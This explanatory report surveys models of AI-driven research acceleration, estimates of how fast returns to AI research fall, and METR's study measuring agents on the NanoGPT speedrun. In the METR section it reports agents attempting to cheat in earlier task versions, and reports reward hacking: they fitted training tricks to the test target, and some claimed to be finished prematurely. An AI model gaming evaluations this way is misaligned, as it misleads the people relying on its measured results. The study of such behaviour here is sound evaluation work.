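A simpler limit is that some algorithms have little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues note that a program already using half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. A modeller would need to know which kinds of algorithm AI is helping to improve to forecast the size of a burst, and Cunningham and colleagues recommend that researchers record this.

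### Faster research without faster progress elsewhere

AI could also become much better at research without becoming equally useful for other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into research, so a lab's algorithms could improve at an accelerating rate while its models' ability to do other work, such as managing a building site, improved no faster than before.

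Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they gain from each improvement in efficiency, and on whether that gain is shrinking. Suppose that for every 1 per cent increase in efficiency, the feedback raises the growth rate of efficiency by 0.2 per cent, while the elasticity of broad capabilities to efficiency falls by 0.3 per cent. Once efficiency has increased tenfold, its growth rate is 58 per cent higher, but the elasticity has halved, so broad capabilities are growing about 21 per cent more slowly than at the start.

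Cunningham and colleagues find such a gap plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, while a lack of training data may hold back other skills. They admit that dividing tasks this cleanly is a strong simplification. An acceleration in easily checked work would probably extend to much of mathematics and programming as well as AI research. It could spread further if, for instance, a narrow system discovered how to make models learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use.

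Because of this distinction, weak effects on the economy don't show that the research loop is weak, and rapidly rising scores on optimisation tasks don't show that AI will soon transform other work. In its note on the paper, METR lists specialisation by algorithm and by capability among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, but it still can't rule out a long and rapid one.

### The recursive reproduction number

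*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, approaches the feedback from the theory of stability. It asks whether a small gain in AI's research ability grows or dies away over successive development cycles. The answer depends on a *recursive reproduction number*,

R = χ × a / σ

- a is the recursive gain, the proportional increase in later research productivity per unit of AI research capability, if labs could use all of it. (It is not the a of the apple-picking model.)
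- χ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this gain that survives testing, integration, training and deployment.
- σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder as capability rises.

Suppose a small step in capability could make later research 6 per cent more productive, but only half of that gain reaches the next model (χ = 0.5). If the same step also makes further progress 2 per cent harder, R is 0.5 × 6/2 = 1.5, and the gain grows from cycle to cycle. If slow reviews or a shortage of test compute cut χ to 0.25, R falls to 0.75 and the gain shrinks from cycle to cycle, even though the agents are the same.

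The threshold is familiar from earlier work. If capability is measured as the logarithm of efficiency, R equals ε × r in the Jones model, and Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues found a closely related condition. The fraction χ is newer. The apple-picking model includes it in c, which covers both how useful an improvement is and whether it gets into the next agent. Separating the two shows that a more autonomous agent won't necessarily strengthen the loop, because χ may be low if the agent's work often fails the lab's tests. χ can also be high in a process that involves many people, if they assess and adopt the agent's ideas efficiently.

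Burtsev also includes the delay before a gain in capability raises research productivity. The delay does not affect whether R exceeds 1, but it limits how quickly anyone could notice. Suppose R is 1.2 and the delay is half a year. If a lab does research extremely fast, a small lead over the expected path grows at most 1.2-fold every half year, or 44 per cent a year. (In this limit R plays the same role as k.) If the lab's research is slower, so that rising difficulty alone would cut its productivity by about 40 per cent a year, the lead grows by only 8 per cent a year, which people would be unlikely to notice in benchmark scores.

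A lab can also make rapid progress with R below 1. In the basic version of the model, more staff or compute speeds everything up without changing R, so a steep capability curve alone is weak evidence of self-amplification.

To show how a burst might unfold, Burtsev simulates progress along a capability scale from 0 (today) to 1 (the limit of the current research approach). Progress gets harder near the limit, while χ rises from a half towards 1. Level 0.5 stands for general AI and 0.8 for a much more capable system. He sets the timescale by assuming that, without any feedback, general AI would arrive in 2050, a date loosely based on expert surveys. The highest values of R in the table follow from his formulas.

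| Recursive gain (a) | Highest R | Years to reach 0.5 | Further years to reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.11 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.29 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a recursive gain of 3, R begins at 0.75, exceeds 1 only between capability levels of about 0.11 and 0.30, and then keeps falling. This produces another burst that ends well before general AI. A scientific breakthrough that raised the limit would increase R immediately, so another burst could follow.

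These dates are illustrations, since Burtsev chose the recursive gains to produce different outcomes. They also suggest that crossing the threshold matters less than its prominence in the theory implies. With a recursive gain of 2.8, R would stay just below 1 throughout, but the dates should differ only slightly from those for a gain of 3. Even the weak feedback in the second row, where R never exceeds 0.18, shortens the second interval by 19 years.

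Burtsev says that existing evidence doesn't separately identify a, χ or σ. Of the three, χ looks the easiest for a lab to estimate, because the lab could track the improvements its agents propose and record how much of their measured benefit carries over to the next model.

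## Estimating how fast the returns to AI research fall

A modeller needs a value for r, the return to research, to forecast whether feedback will grow or die away. Modellers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both are logarithmic rates, so if efficiency triples each year while effort doubles, r is ln 3/ln 2 = 1.58.

The ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth equals r only on a balanced growth path, where efficiency and effort both grow at constant rates. In the Jones equation, the growth rate of efficiency, gA, itself grows at the rate p × gR − β × gA, where gR is the growth rate of effort. If gA is constant, this expression is zero, so gA/gR equals p/β, which is r.

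The ratio can be a very poor estimate of r off that path. Suppose p and β are both 1, so r is 1, and effort and efficiency have each been growing 1.5-fold a year. Labs then start to triple their effort every year. Efficiency growth takes time to respond, so the ratio falls to 0.37 at first, then rises to 0.64 after one year and 0.84 after two.

AI research may be in such a period now. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r is about 1, because they put the growth of both efficiency and effort at about threefold a year. They leave out the compute that labs use to run agents, since it probably still accounts for little of the labs' spending and their efficiency figure dates from 2024. But if it accounted for 5 per cent of research spending and grew 100-fold in six months, as its share of OpenAI's research compute did, effort would rise 2.1-fold over those months instead of 1.7-fold, and the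 ratio would fall from 1 to 0.73.

### Errors in the two series

A proportional error in either series biases the estimate of r only if the size of the error changes over time. If a fifth of a lab's staff always work in sales, total headcount grows at the same rate as the number of researchers. But suppose headcount triples each year for two years while the researchers' share of it falls from 60 to 40 per cent. Headcount has then grown ninefold but the number of researchers only sixfold. If efficiency also triples each year, an analyst who uses headcount will calculate an r of 1 when it should be 1.23.

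It is often unclear what to count as effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the example of chess programs. An analyst could count only the people who work on the best programs, or everyone who does research on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow group usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so counting only that group gives a lower r. Leaving out an input makes r too high, for example if better software came partly from more experimental compute but the analyst counts only people.

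Erdil and colleagues suggest, as a basic test, that any measure of effort should explain progress better than assuming that effort has no effect. Many measures fail this test, which means that the data are often too weak to show which measure is right, not that research is useless.

Efficiency is also hard to measure, because nobody observes it directly. Researchers usually estimate how much of the gain in capability came from more training compute and attribute the rest to better algorithms. Their efficiency estimates therefore include the effect of anything else that raises capability, such as better data, unless they separate it out.

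### Estimates from the wider economy and from other software

The best-known estimates come from Bloom and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that research productivity had fallen in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. They reported only cases where they could match a record of progress to the research behind it. For example, they gave up on the falling price of light because it depended on work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they couldn't put together a series that covered all that work.

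Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports an earlier estimate of r for the US economy as a whole of about 0.32. At that value, cumulative research has to grow almost ninefold to double productivity. Epoch AI's own replication gives a median of 0.25, which would require a 16-fold increase.

Returns in software look higher. The best data come from Stockfish, a chess program. Its developers estimate how much each update improves its play, and Epoch AI converted these gains into savings in computing time. It measured effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. The estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 is still plausible. But the number of tests is closer to a measure of experimental compute than of human work, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to a lab with far more researchers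 and the same number of chips.

For four other kinds of software, the median estimates are all above 1:

- 1.1 for linear programming, a method of optimisation;
- 1.4 for computer vision, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4;
- 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error;
- 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems.

These estimates are much weaker evidence than the chess result. In each case, Epoch AI had only one average growth rate for efficiency, and it measured effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers. The reinforcement learning figure also describes how much data a program needs rather than how much compute.

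Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) bases its range for AI on these results, adjusted by judgement rather than measurement. It argues that improvements made after the main training run, and methods that let models think faster, could raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities that efficiency figures don't capture could plausibly double it again. This gives a range of 1–4, which Forethought lowers to 0.5–2 for constant hardware.

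Forethought also makes a rough calculation for algorithms in general. Their efficiency on large problems has improved by a median of 28 per cent a year, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates has grown by about 7 per cent a year, "give or take a percent or two". Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. Using logarithmic rates gives 3.6, with a range of 2.9 to 5.1 if the 7 per cent is off by two points in either direction.

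All these estimates describe progress before 2025. Cunningham and colleagues' newer figure of about 1 uses recent data on staff and chips but still relies on the older estimate that efficiency triples each year.

### How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing

That threefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied pre-training up to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists it alongside a figure of fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and one of about threefold that other researchers derived from the falling prices of open models. The agreement among the three is weaker support than it looks, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the other two measure different things.

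Cunningham and colleagues also cite Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), who estimate 3.5-fold a year for all stages of training. Ho's best guess, published through Epoch AI in February 2026, is tenfold and also covers all stages. Part of the gap between threefold and tenfold is therefore due to post-training, the later stages that include teaching a model to reason. Labs publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to fit a reliable trend.

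The highest figure is about 60-fold a year, from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI. For each level of capability, the analysis identifies the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them and fits a line to them. It then averages the slopes using subjective weights. The result measures how quickly developers catch up with a level that someone has already reached.

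Matching an existing model can take much less compute than building the first model at that level. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called *distillation*. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities and used 3 per cent as much training compute. Distillation doesn't help a lab that is trying to build the first model at a new level, because there is no model at that level to copy.

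At the other extreme, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds growth of only about 1.6-fold a year when training data and model size stay fixed. This figure excludes improvements in data, which may explain much of the difference. Ho points out that at tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the two designs don't look different enough for a gain that large.

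Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that the missing factor is better training data. As evidence of how much labs care about data, he notes that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each have revenue of around $1 billion, and he guesses that spending on data may be growing as fast as spending on compute. If he is right, analysts who credit the gains to researchers and chips leave out an input, and their estimates of r are too high.

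The statistical methods also add uncertainty. Some analysts follow the MIRI approach and fit a line through the models that reached a given capability level with the least compute. They often have only a handful of models to fit, and this has produced rates as absurd as 30,000-fold a year. Ho and colleagues instead fitted a single statistical model to all their data, assuming that every lab had equally good software at any given time. Ho now calls this assumption clearly false and accepts that it may have made their growth rate up to nine times too high.

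A simpler check is to compare two models that used the same training compute, such as GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b five years after GPT-3, and it does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates from this comparison that efficiency grew two- to fivefold a year.

The table shows what each rate implies for r if research effort doubles or triples every year. It also includes a 2.1-fold figure from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compares later methods with the LSTM.

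| Source | What it covers | Growth per year | r if effort doubles | r if effort triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pre-training, compared with an LSTM | 2.1-fold | 1.07 | 0.68 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training | 3-fold | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | All training | 3.5-fold | 1.81 | 1.14 |
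| Epoch AI | All training | 10-fold | 3.32 | 2.10 |
| MIRI | Catching up | 60-fold | 5.91 | 3.73 |

The bottom row is the least useful for forecasting the frontier because it divides a catch-up rate by the effort of the leading labs, which are not the ones catching up. Even without that row, r ranges from 0.43 to 3.32. Ho's own 80 per cent interval of twofold to fiftyfold gives values from 0.63 to 3.56 if effort triples. We can't tell from these numbers whether r is above or below 1.

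### Why the cause of falling returns matters

Even an exact value of r wouldn't show why returns fall. Researchers may have used up the easy ideas, be duplicating each other's work, or lack the compute to test their ideas.

The first two causes correspond to β and p in the Jones equation, and r depends only on their ratio. Suppose that efficiency is doubling every year in two fields when automation raises research effort 100-fold, and that effort then stays constant. In the first field, nobody duplicates work but ideas quickly get harder to find (p and β are both 1). In the second, researchers duplicate a lot of work but ideas get harder to find only slowly (p and β are both 0.3). Both fields have an r of 1.

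| Cause of falling returns | Time to double efficiency | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas quickly get harder to find | 5 days | 14.8 years |
| Researchers duplicate work | 102 days | 8.5 years |

A government would have less than a week to prepare before efficiency doubled in the first field. It would have over three months in the second, but progress there would slow much less afterwards. Better coordination could also help in the second field by reducing duplicated work, whereas it can't bring back easy ideas that people have already used.

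Erdil and colleagues cite two reviews of earlier estimates, both by Neves and Sequeira, that give some evidence on which cause is stronger in the wider economy. One found that a larger stock of ideas makes new ones only slightly harder to find, while the other found that returns fall fairly strongly when more people work at the same time. Neither review is about AI, and automated researchers may coordinate much better or worse than people.

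A lab can remedy a shortage of experimental compute differently, by buying more chips. Suppose research effort is proportional to the square root of the product of researchers and compute. Doubling both then doubles effort, but doubling only the number of researchers raises it by 41 per cent, so the return to adding researchers is half of r. An r of 1.2 estimated from a period when labs were adding chips would become 0.6 for automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips. But the square-root formula is a guess about how well researchers can make up for missing compute.

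### Can researchers make up for a lack of compute?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from labs' behaviour. They collected data on DeepMind for 2014–2024, OpenAI for 2016–2024, Anthropic for 2022–2024 and DeepSeek for 2023–2024. (Their regressions use 27 yearly observations, although these dates add up to 25.)

The method relies on the fall in the price of compute relative to researchers' wages, which has been large. If chips can easily do the work of people, a cost-conscious lab will respond by buying much more compute per employee. If research needs chips and people in fixed proportions, the lab will hardly change the mix. The *elasticity of substitution* is the percentage rise in compute per employee when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. Compute and labour are substitutes if it is above 1 and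 complements if it is below 1.

The baseline specification gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The other specification assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Such experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, because models have grown faster than compute has become cheaper. This specification gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

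These estimates lead to opposite forecasts. With an elasticity of 2.58, automated researchers could keep raising research effort without more chips. With an elasticity below 1, fixed compute limits how far extra labour can raise it. At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, with equal weights on labour and compute, ten times the labour raises research effort by 82 per cent, and unlimited labour only doubles it. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as technology advanced, in which case human researchers could have set off explosive progress without AI.

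If the baseline were correct, taking the size of the largest models into account should not have changed the estimate, but it lowered the estimate from 2.58 to about zero. The baseline is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. Calculating them another way gives an elasticity of 0.89, slightly below 1 and so on the side of complements, although Whitfill and Wu report that all their checks support the same conclusions.

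The second specification also has a serious weakness, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of frontier-sized experiments a lab could run never changed, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments, although the two sources may define research differently.

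Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They cite the poor data and say it is also unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises with the size of training runs, which is where the two specifications differ. As a cheap alternative to experiments inside labs, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected little from either alone but a lot from both together, that would suggest that researchers and compute are strong complements. The answers would only be opinions, but managers know far more about their own bottlenecks than outsiders do.

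### Improvements that only pay off at scale

Training compute could limit progress even if experiments were free. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* examines this by removing improvements from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it needs to reach the same performance. Most of the changes each saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, the changes made training 7.9 times as efficient, while multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times. Multiplying the gains from separate papers would therefore overestimate progress.

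These small gains explain little of the historical record. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10^22 calculations, the 2023 level on the trend for notable models, and could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better division of compute between model size and training data (Chinchilla scaling) contributed 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6. The first two gains grow with scale and make up 88 per cent of the total, measured logarithmically. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain Ho and colleagues estimated, and it depends on a huge extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

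If gains grow with scale, efficiency can seem to improve when nobody has discovered anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a lab that trains the same modern design with ever more compute. Compared with an LSTM, its efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, it stays constant at about twofold. A simple formula describes this:

measured efficiency = N × T^b

N is the contribution of new ideas, T is training compute, and b sets how much the older gains increase with scale. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models, a value of about 0.35 for b reproduces the 63 per cent.

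Suppose efficiency appears to triple each year, but a factor of 1.63 comes from this effect. New ideas then contribute only a factor of 3/1.63 = 1.84. If research effort also triples each year, r appears to be 1, but for a lab with fixed training compute it is 0.56.

Progress could even stop. In the extreme formula from the first section, where capability is T × min(A, T), better algorithms add nothing once A reaches T, so the feedback from capability to research would end. The unused ideas would become useful when the lab got more compute. With T at 100 and A at 200, capability is 10,000, and doubling the lab's compute would immediately raise it to 40,000. Automated research without new chips could therefore produce a long stall followed by a jump when the chips arrived.

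Limited compute would also make such improvements harder to discover, since they may look unimpressive in a small test. This weakens the argument that automated researchers could get by with small experiments.

However, scale can't explain all recent progress. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before his article without much growth in training compute, which he thinks better data explains more easily. Cunningham and colleagues add that labs may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, labs would have reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed scale, as academic groups with small budgets already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an efficiency gain of 1.5-fold a year at small scale, but that figure comes from a period when the best-funded researchers were working on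 increasingly large models. Progress could be faster if they all had to work at a fixed scale.

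## Measuring where an agent's returns fall below a human's

Estimates of r from past data mostly describe research done by people. Comparing how quickly an agent's returns and a person's returns fall requires measuring both on the same problem. In July 2026, METR proposed doing this with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which agent and human progress are equal. It then estimated the horizons of six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun.

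### The procedure

The method has five steps:

1. Choose an optimisation problem and a version of the code to start from.
2. Estimate how much it costs for people to improve that version by another 1 per cent.
3. Run the agent with a large budget and record its best result so far against the money spent.
4. Test the agent's solutions again after the run, since some of the apparent gains will be luck.
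5. Find the budget at which the agent's curve meets the human line.

Suppose a 1 per cent gain costs $2,500 of human work. An agent gains 1 per cent with its first $1,000 but only 1.2 per cent in total after spending $3,000. A person would gain 0.4 per cent for $1,000 and 1.2 per cent for $3,000, so the agent's horizon is $3,000.

METR calculates its time horizons from passes and failures. The new method uses a continuous score, so a single run can show a small difference between two models. It also counts the cost of experiments, which a comparison of working hours leaves out.

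The test problem should resemble the work of leading labs, have one clear measure of success and produce regular small gains. If progress came from one breakthrough every few months, researchers could learn little about either people or agents from a few days of work. Results also have to be easy to check. METR thinks the speedrun meets most of its criteria, although the model is far smaller than frontier models. It warns that the criteria it added for convenience could make agents look more useful than they are in ordinary AI research.

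The starting version should be old enough that other agents haven't improved it, but recent enough that the agent's training data doesn't include later improvements. Meeting both conditions is hard on a public problem.

### The horizon and the cost saving

The expenditure horizon is larger than the amount an agent saves. The *cost saving* is what people would have charged for the agent's improvements minus what the agent cost, measured at the point where a greedy lab would switch back to people. This saving falls to zero by the time spending on the agent reaches the horizon.

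Suppose an agent finds a 1 per cent improvement for $1,000 and then nothing more, and people need $2,500 for the same improvement. The agent saves $1,500, and its horizon is $2,500. If it had spent only $100, it would have saved $2,400, but its horizon would still be $2,500. The two measures are close when the agent makes nearly all its progress almost immediately, giving an L-shaped curve, but can be far apart when progress is more gradual. METR considers the saving a somewhat better measure of an agent's economic value, but it reports the horizon because that is easier to explain and estimate.

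### What a 1 per cent gain costs a person

Contributors to the speedrun set 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Nobody logged the hours they worked, so METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who had set 25 of the records, and asked them in detail about six records.

Those six records took an estimated 142 hours and gained 9.8 per cent in total, or about 14.5 hours for each 1 per cent. One record took 5 hours and gained 1.3 per cent, while another took 16 hours and gained 0.3 per cent. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, the cost ranged from about $580 to $8,000 per 1 per cent. Most of the time went on ideas that failed. For one record, a contributor spent about 20 of his 25 hours exploring before he had a hypothesis worth testing.

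METR also gave the code changes and discussions for every record to Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, to estimate the hours of work. The estimates averaged 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1 per cent, but they were too low for the six records that the contributors had described. For one of these, the contributor reported 40 hours of reading and experiments, but the finished change was small and the model estimated about 7 hours. METR multiplied all the estimates by 1.58 to make the totals for the six records match. This gives about 16 hours per 1 per cent, or $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

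The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric...*, a news article on the study, reports that both approaches gave roughly 16 hours. They agree partly because METR used the interviews to correct the model. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the correction runs from 1.07 to 2.62, so the cost could be from about $1,600 to $3,900 even if everything else is right.

The corrected estimate of total human effort is about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000. Roughly the first $50,000 covers the records before number 19, when a 1 per cent gain cost only about $200. Contributors were then mostly catching up with published research. In an earlier note, METR (2026) traced the source of each idea in the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times faster. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries accounted for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for 3.0 and ideas invented in the speedrun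 for 1.6. The low early cost excludes the work of writing those papers and libraries.

From record 19 onwards, contributors cut training time by another 57 per cent through many small improvements, none larger than 8 per cent. This is equivalent to about 85 successive gains of 1 per cent. Dividing the remaining $200,000 by 85 gives about $2,350 per 1 per cent gain, which is consistent with METR's figure.

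The cost of each gain also stayed roughly constant as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, although most growth models would predict an increase. In the Jones equation, doubling efficiency multiplies the research needed for the next 1 per cent gain by 2^β. A constant cost means β is close to zero, so ideas aren't getting harder to find. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range.

The interviews suggest another explanation. Neither contributor thought experience had made improvements quicker to find. Their tools and intuitions had improved, but fewer good ideas were left, and the two effects seemed to cancel out. If so, each hour of work represented more research effort by the end, and ideas did get harder to find even though the hours needed per improvement stayed level. Those hours could also have risen without showing in the data, which leave out anyone who worked for weeks without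 setting a record.

### What the agents achieved

The six agents started from record 78, a training time of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. METR let each run spend up to $10,000 over five days and gave the agents continuous access to 32 H100 chips so they could run experiments in parallel. It also prompted them to keep going, because agents often said they had finished without trying very hard.

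Agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task, so METR kept the clock and the test of the finished model in files that the agents couldn't edit. It also checked that the model was untrained when the clock started, so that an agent couldn't submit one it had trained in advance.

OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress during their runs, but METR found no real gain when it retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. Their horizons were $2,300 and $3,300, and none of the other models had a longer one. People would have produced Opus 4.8's gain for about $3,750, and could have gained about 4 per cent with the $10,000 that a full run cost.

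METR then asked the speedrun's maintainer whether he would accept the ten main changes that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had made. He would have merged seven, though he considered four of those less general. His favourite, from GPT-5.5, was a faster way of loading training data, which saved about 0.4 per cent. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models.

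The changes he rejected accounted for a large part of the gains. METR estimates that he would have accepted about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's, which leaves gains of 0.9 and 0.5 per cent. At METR's estimate of human costs, those gains are worth about $2,250 and $1,250 of human work. The published horizons don't include this deduction.

The speedrun's history is weak evidence that people have deep ideas and agents have shallow ones. In the earlier note, METR rated the four records credited to AI systems as shallow or moderate, but found them similar to a random sample of recent human records.

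### How the assumed human cost changes the horizon

METR recalculated the two longest horizons assuming a 1 per cent gain costs people $1,000 or $10,000 instead of $2,500. Dividing each horizon by the assumed human cost per 1 per cent gain also gives the agent's gain at that point.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain at the horizon | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain at the horizon |
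|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

METR argues that a wrong estimate of human cost should affect the horizon much more than the gain from agents. This is true between the second and third rows, where Opus 4.8's horizon more than quadruples but its gain rises by only 0.12 percentage points, but not between the first and second, where the gain rises elevenfold. METR also says the models' ranking is roughly preserved, though GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead in the first row.

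Opus 4.8's horizon is so sensitive because the agent progressed at nearly the human rate for a long time. Between $120 and $3,300 of spending, it gained another 1.2 per cent, or 1 per cent for every $2,650. Its curve therefore ran almost parallel to the human line, so a small change in that line's slope could move the point where the two cross a long way.

The $14,400 horizon exceeds the $10,000 that METR was willing to spend on a run, so it seems to rest on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have found nothing more. If the agent had kept improving, its horizon in that row would be longer.

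The table also puts an upper limit on the money Opus 4.8 could have saved at METR's central estimate of $2,500, if its curve crosses each human line only once. The first row shows that it gained less than 1 per cent per $1,000 at every budget above $120, and it had gained only 1.32 per cent by its horizon of $3,300. In the best case it would have made that gain for $1,320, saving $1,980. The same reasoning gives a maximum saving of $1,380 for GPT-5.5. The real savings could be much smaller, because both agents may have made their gains later.

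### How the measurement can go wrong

The same program takes a slightly different time on each run and on each machine, so noise can look like progress. One contributor re-ran an 86.10-second record and got 86.74 seconds, a difference of 0.7 per cent. That is nearly half of Opus 4.8's total gain.

An agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will tend to pick ones whose measured times were lucky. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions. If none were faster than the original and each measured time typically varied by 0.3 per cent, the best of the 650 would still appear about 0.9 per cent faster. To correct for this, METR re-ran every solution reported as progress, along with the three best from each $500 of spending, at least 40 times. The improvements that GPT-5.5 measured separately during its run add up to at least 1.6 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent on re-testing.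 Some of that gap may also come from overlap between the changes.

METR ran each model only once at full budget, and its error bands cover the noise in timing a given solution. Re-testing that solution can't show whether the agent was lucky to find it. The same agent might have found different improvements on a second run, so the gap between $2,300 and $3,300 is weak evidence that Opus 4.8 is better than GPT-5.5.

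The starting record contained improvements from other agents, which may have shortened the measured horizons. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because each of the four records credited to AI systems also credits a person, and nobody has published how much those systems cost to run or how often they failed.

**The agent may remember the answers.** In one of the discarded runs from the November 2024 version (record 12), Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and began with an idea from record 14. GPT-5.5 never said it was working from memory, but it made changes very similar to those in three later records. For the main runs, METR asked the models about records after number 78, and none knew any. This is reassuring, but a model could have absorbed a useful idea without being able to say which record it came from.

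A lab may also have trained its model on the speedrun itself. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said whether they do this. In one place METR expects such training to make the horizon too short, and in another it expects the training to overstate the agent's returns. Overstated returns seem more likely, at least for small budgets, because the agent could quickly apply tricks it had already practised. Testing agents on several unrelated problems would make this less of a worry.

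**A solution may work only in the test.** Opus 4.8 saved about 0.55 per cent by continuing to train past the planned end and stopping as soon as the model reached the target score. GPT-5.5 saved about 0.5 per cent by freezing part of the network when the score had almost reached the target. METR considers such changes a form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. The maintainer thought that some of the underlying techniques were reasonable, but that the agents had fitted them too closely to this one target. Re-running a program 40 times doesn't catch this problem, because the program does reach the target sooner.

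**The agents' experiments may be wasteful.** If a better set-up halved the cost of every result, Opus 4.8 would reach 1.32 per cent for $1,650 instead of $3,300. A lab that stopped there would save $1,650 instead of nothing. The horizon would hardly change, as METR expects, because an agent that never gains more than 1.5 per cent can't have a horizon above $3,750. METR also noticed, informally, that agents became slightly more ambitious when they could run experiments in parallel, so a better set-up might also increase the total gain.

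This comparison includes the cost of experiments for agents but not for people. That makes little difference here, because including the two contributors' spending on computing would raise the human cost by less than a tenth. On a problem where people also need expensive experiments, leaving out what they spend on them would make agents look much worse than they are.

**People think about the problem when they aren't working on it.** One contributor told METR that he had spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, on top of the time he attributed to individual records. That is 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the 24-hour average for the six records in the interviews. If the other contributor did the same, a 1 per cent gain would take about 31 hours and cost $4,700, and Opus 4.8's horizon would roughly double. Elsewhere, METR describes one contributor's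 background thinking as only several days, which would barely change these estimates.

The wage is uncertain too. METR chose $150 an hour to match a starting salary of $300,000 for a junior AI researcher. If the people doing this work could earn twice as much elsewhere, every human gain would cost twice as much. The two contributors may also be faster than most people who try, which would make METR's estimate too low for a typical researcher.

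### Days, weeks or months of human work

Cunningham and Shetty gave two values for an agent's work in April 2026, a week and a month of professional effort, and both rest on thin evidence. They call the month a very loose reading of what was known. For the week, they cite a tentative estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that an AI had made between a few days' and slightly more than a week's progress on one task.

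The speedrun results are closer to the bottom of Greenblatt's range. At 16 hours per 1 per cent, Opus 4.8's gain is worth 24 hours of human work, or three working days, and the part the maintainer would accept is worth less than two days. A 40-hour week of human work would produce a gain of 2.5 per cent, and a month roughly 10 per cent. A month therefore looks too high for an agent working alone on code as well tuned as this. This doesn't prove that the April estimates were wrong, because agents may do better on other problems or from a starting point no agent has touched.

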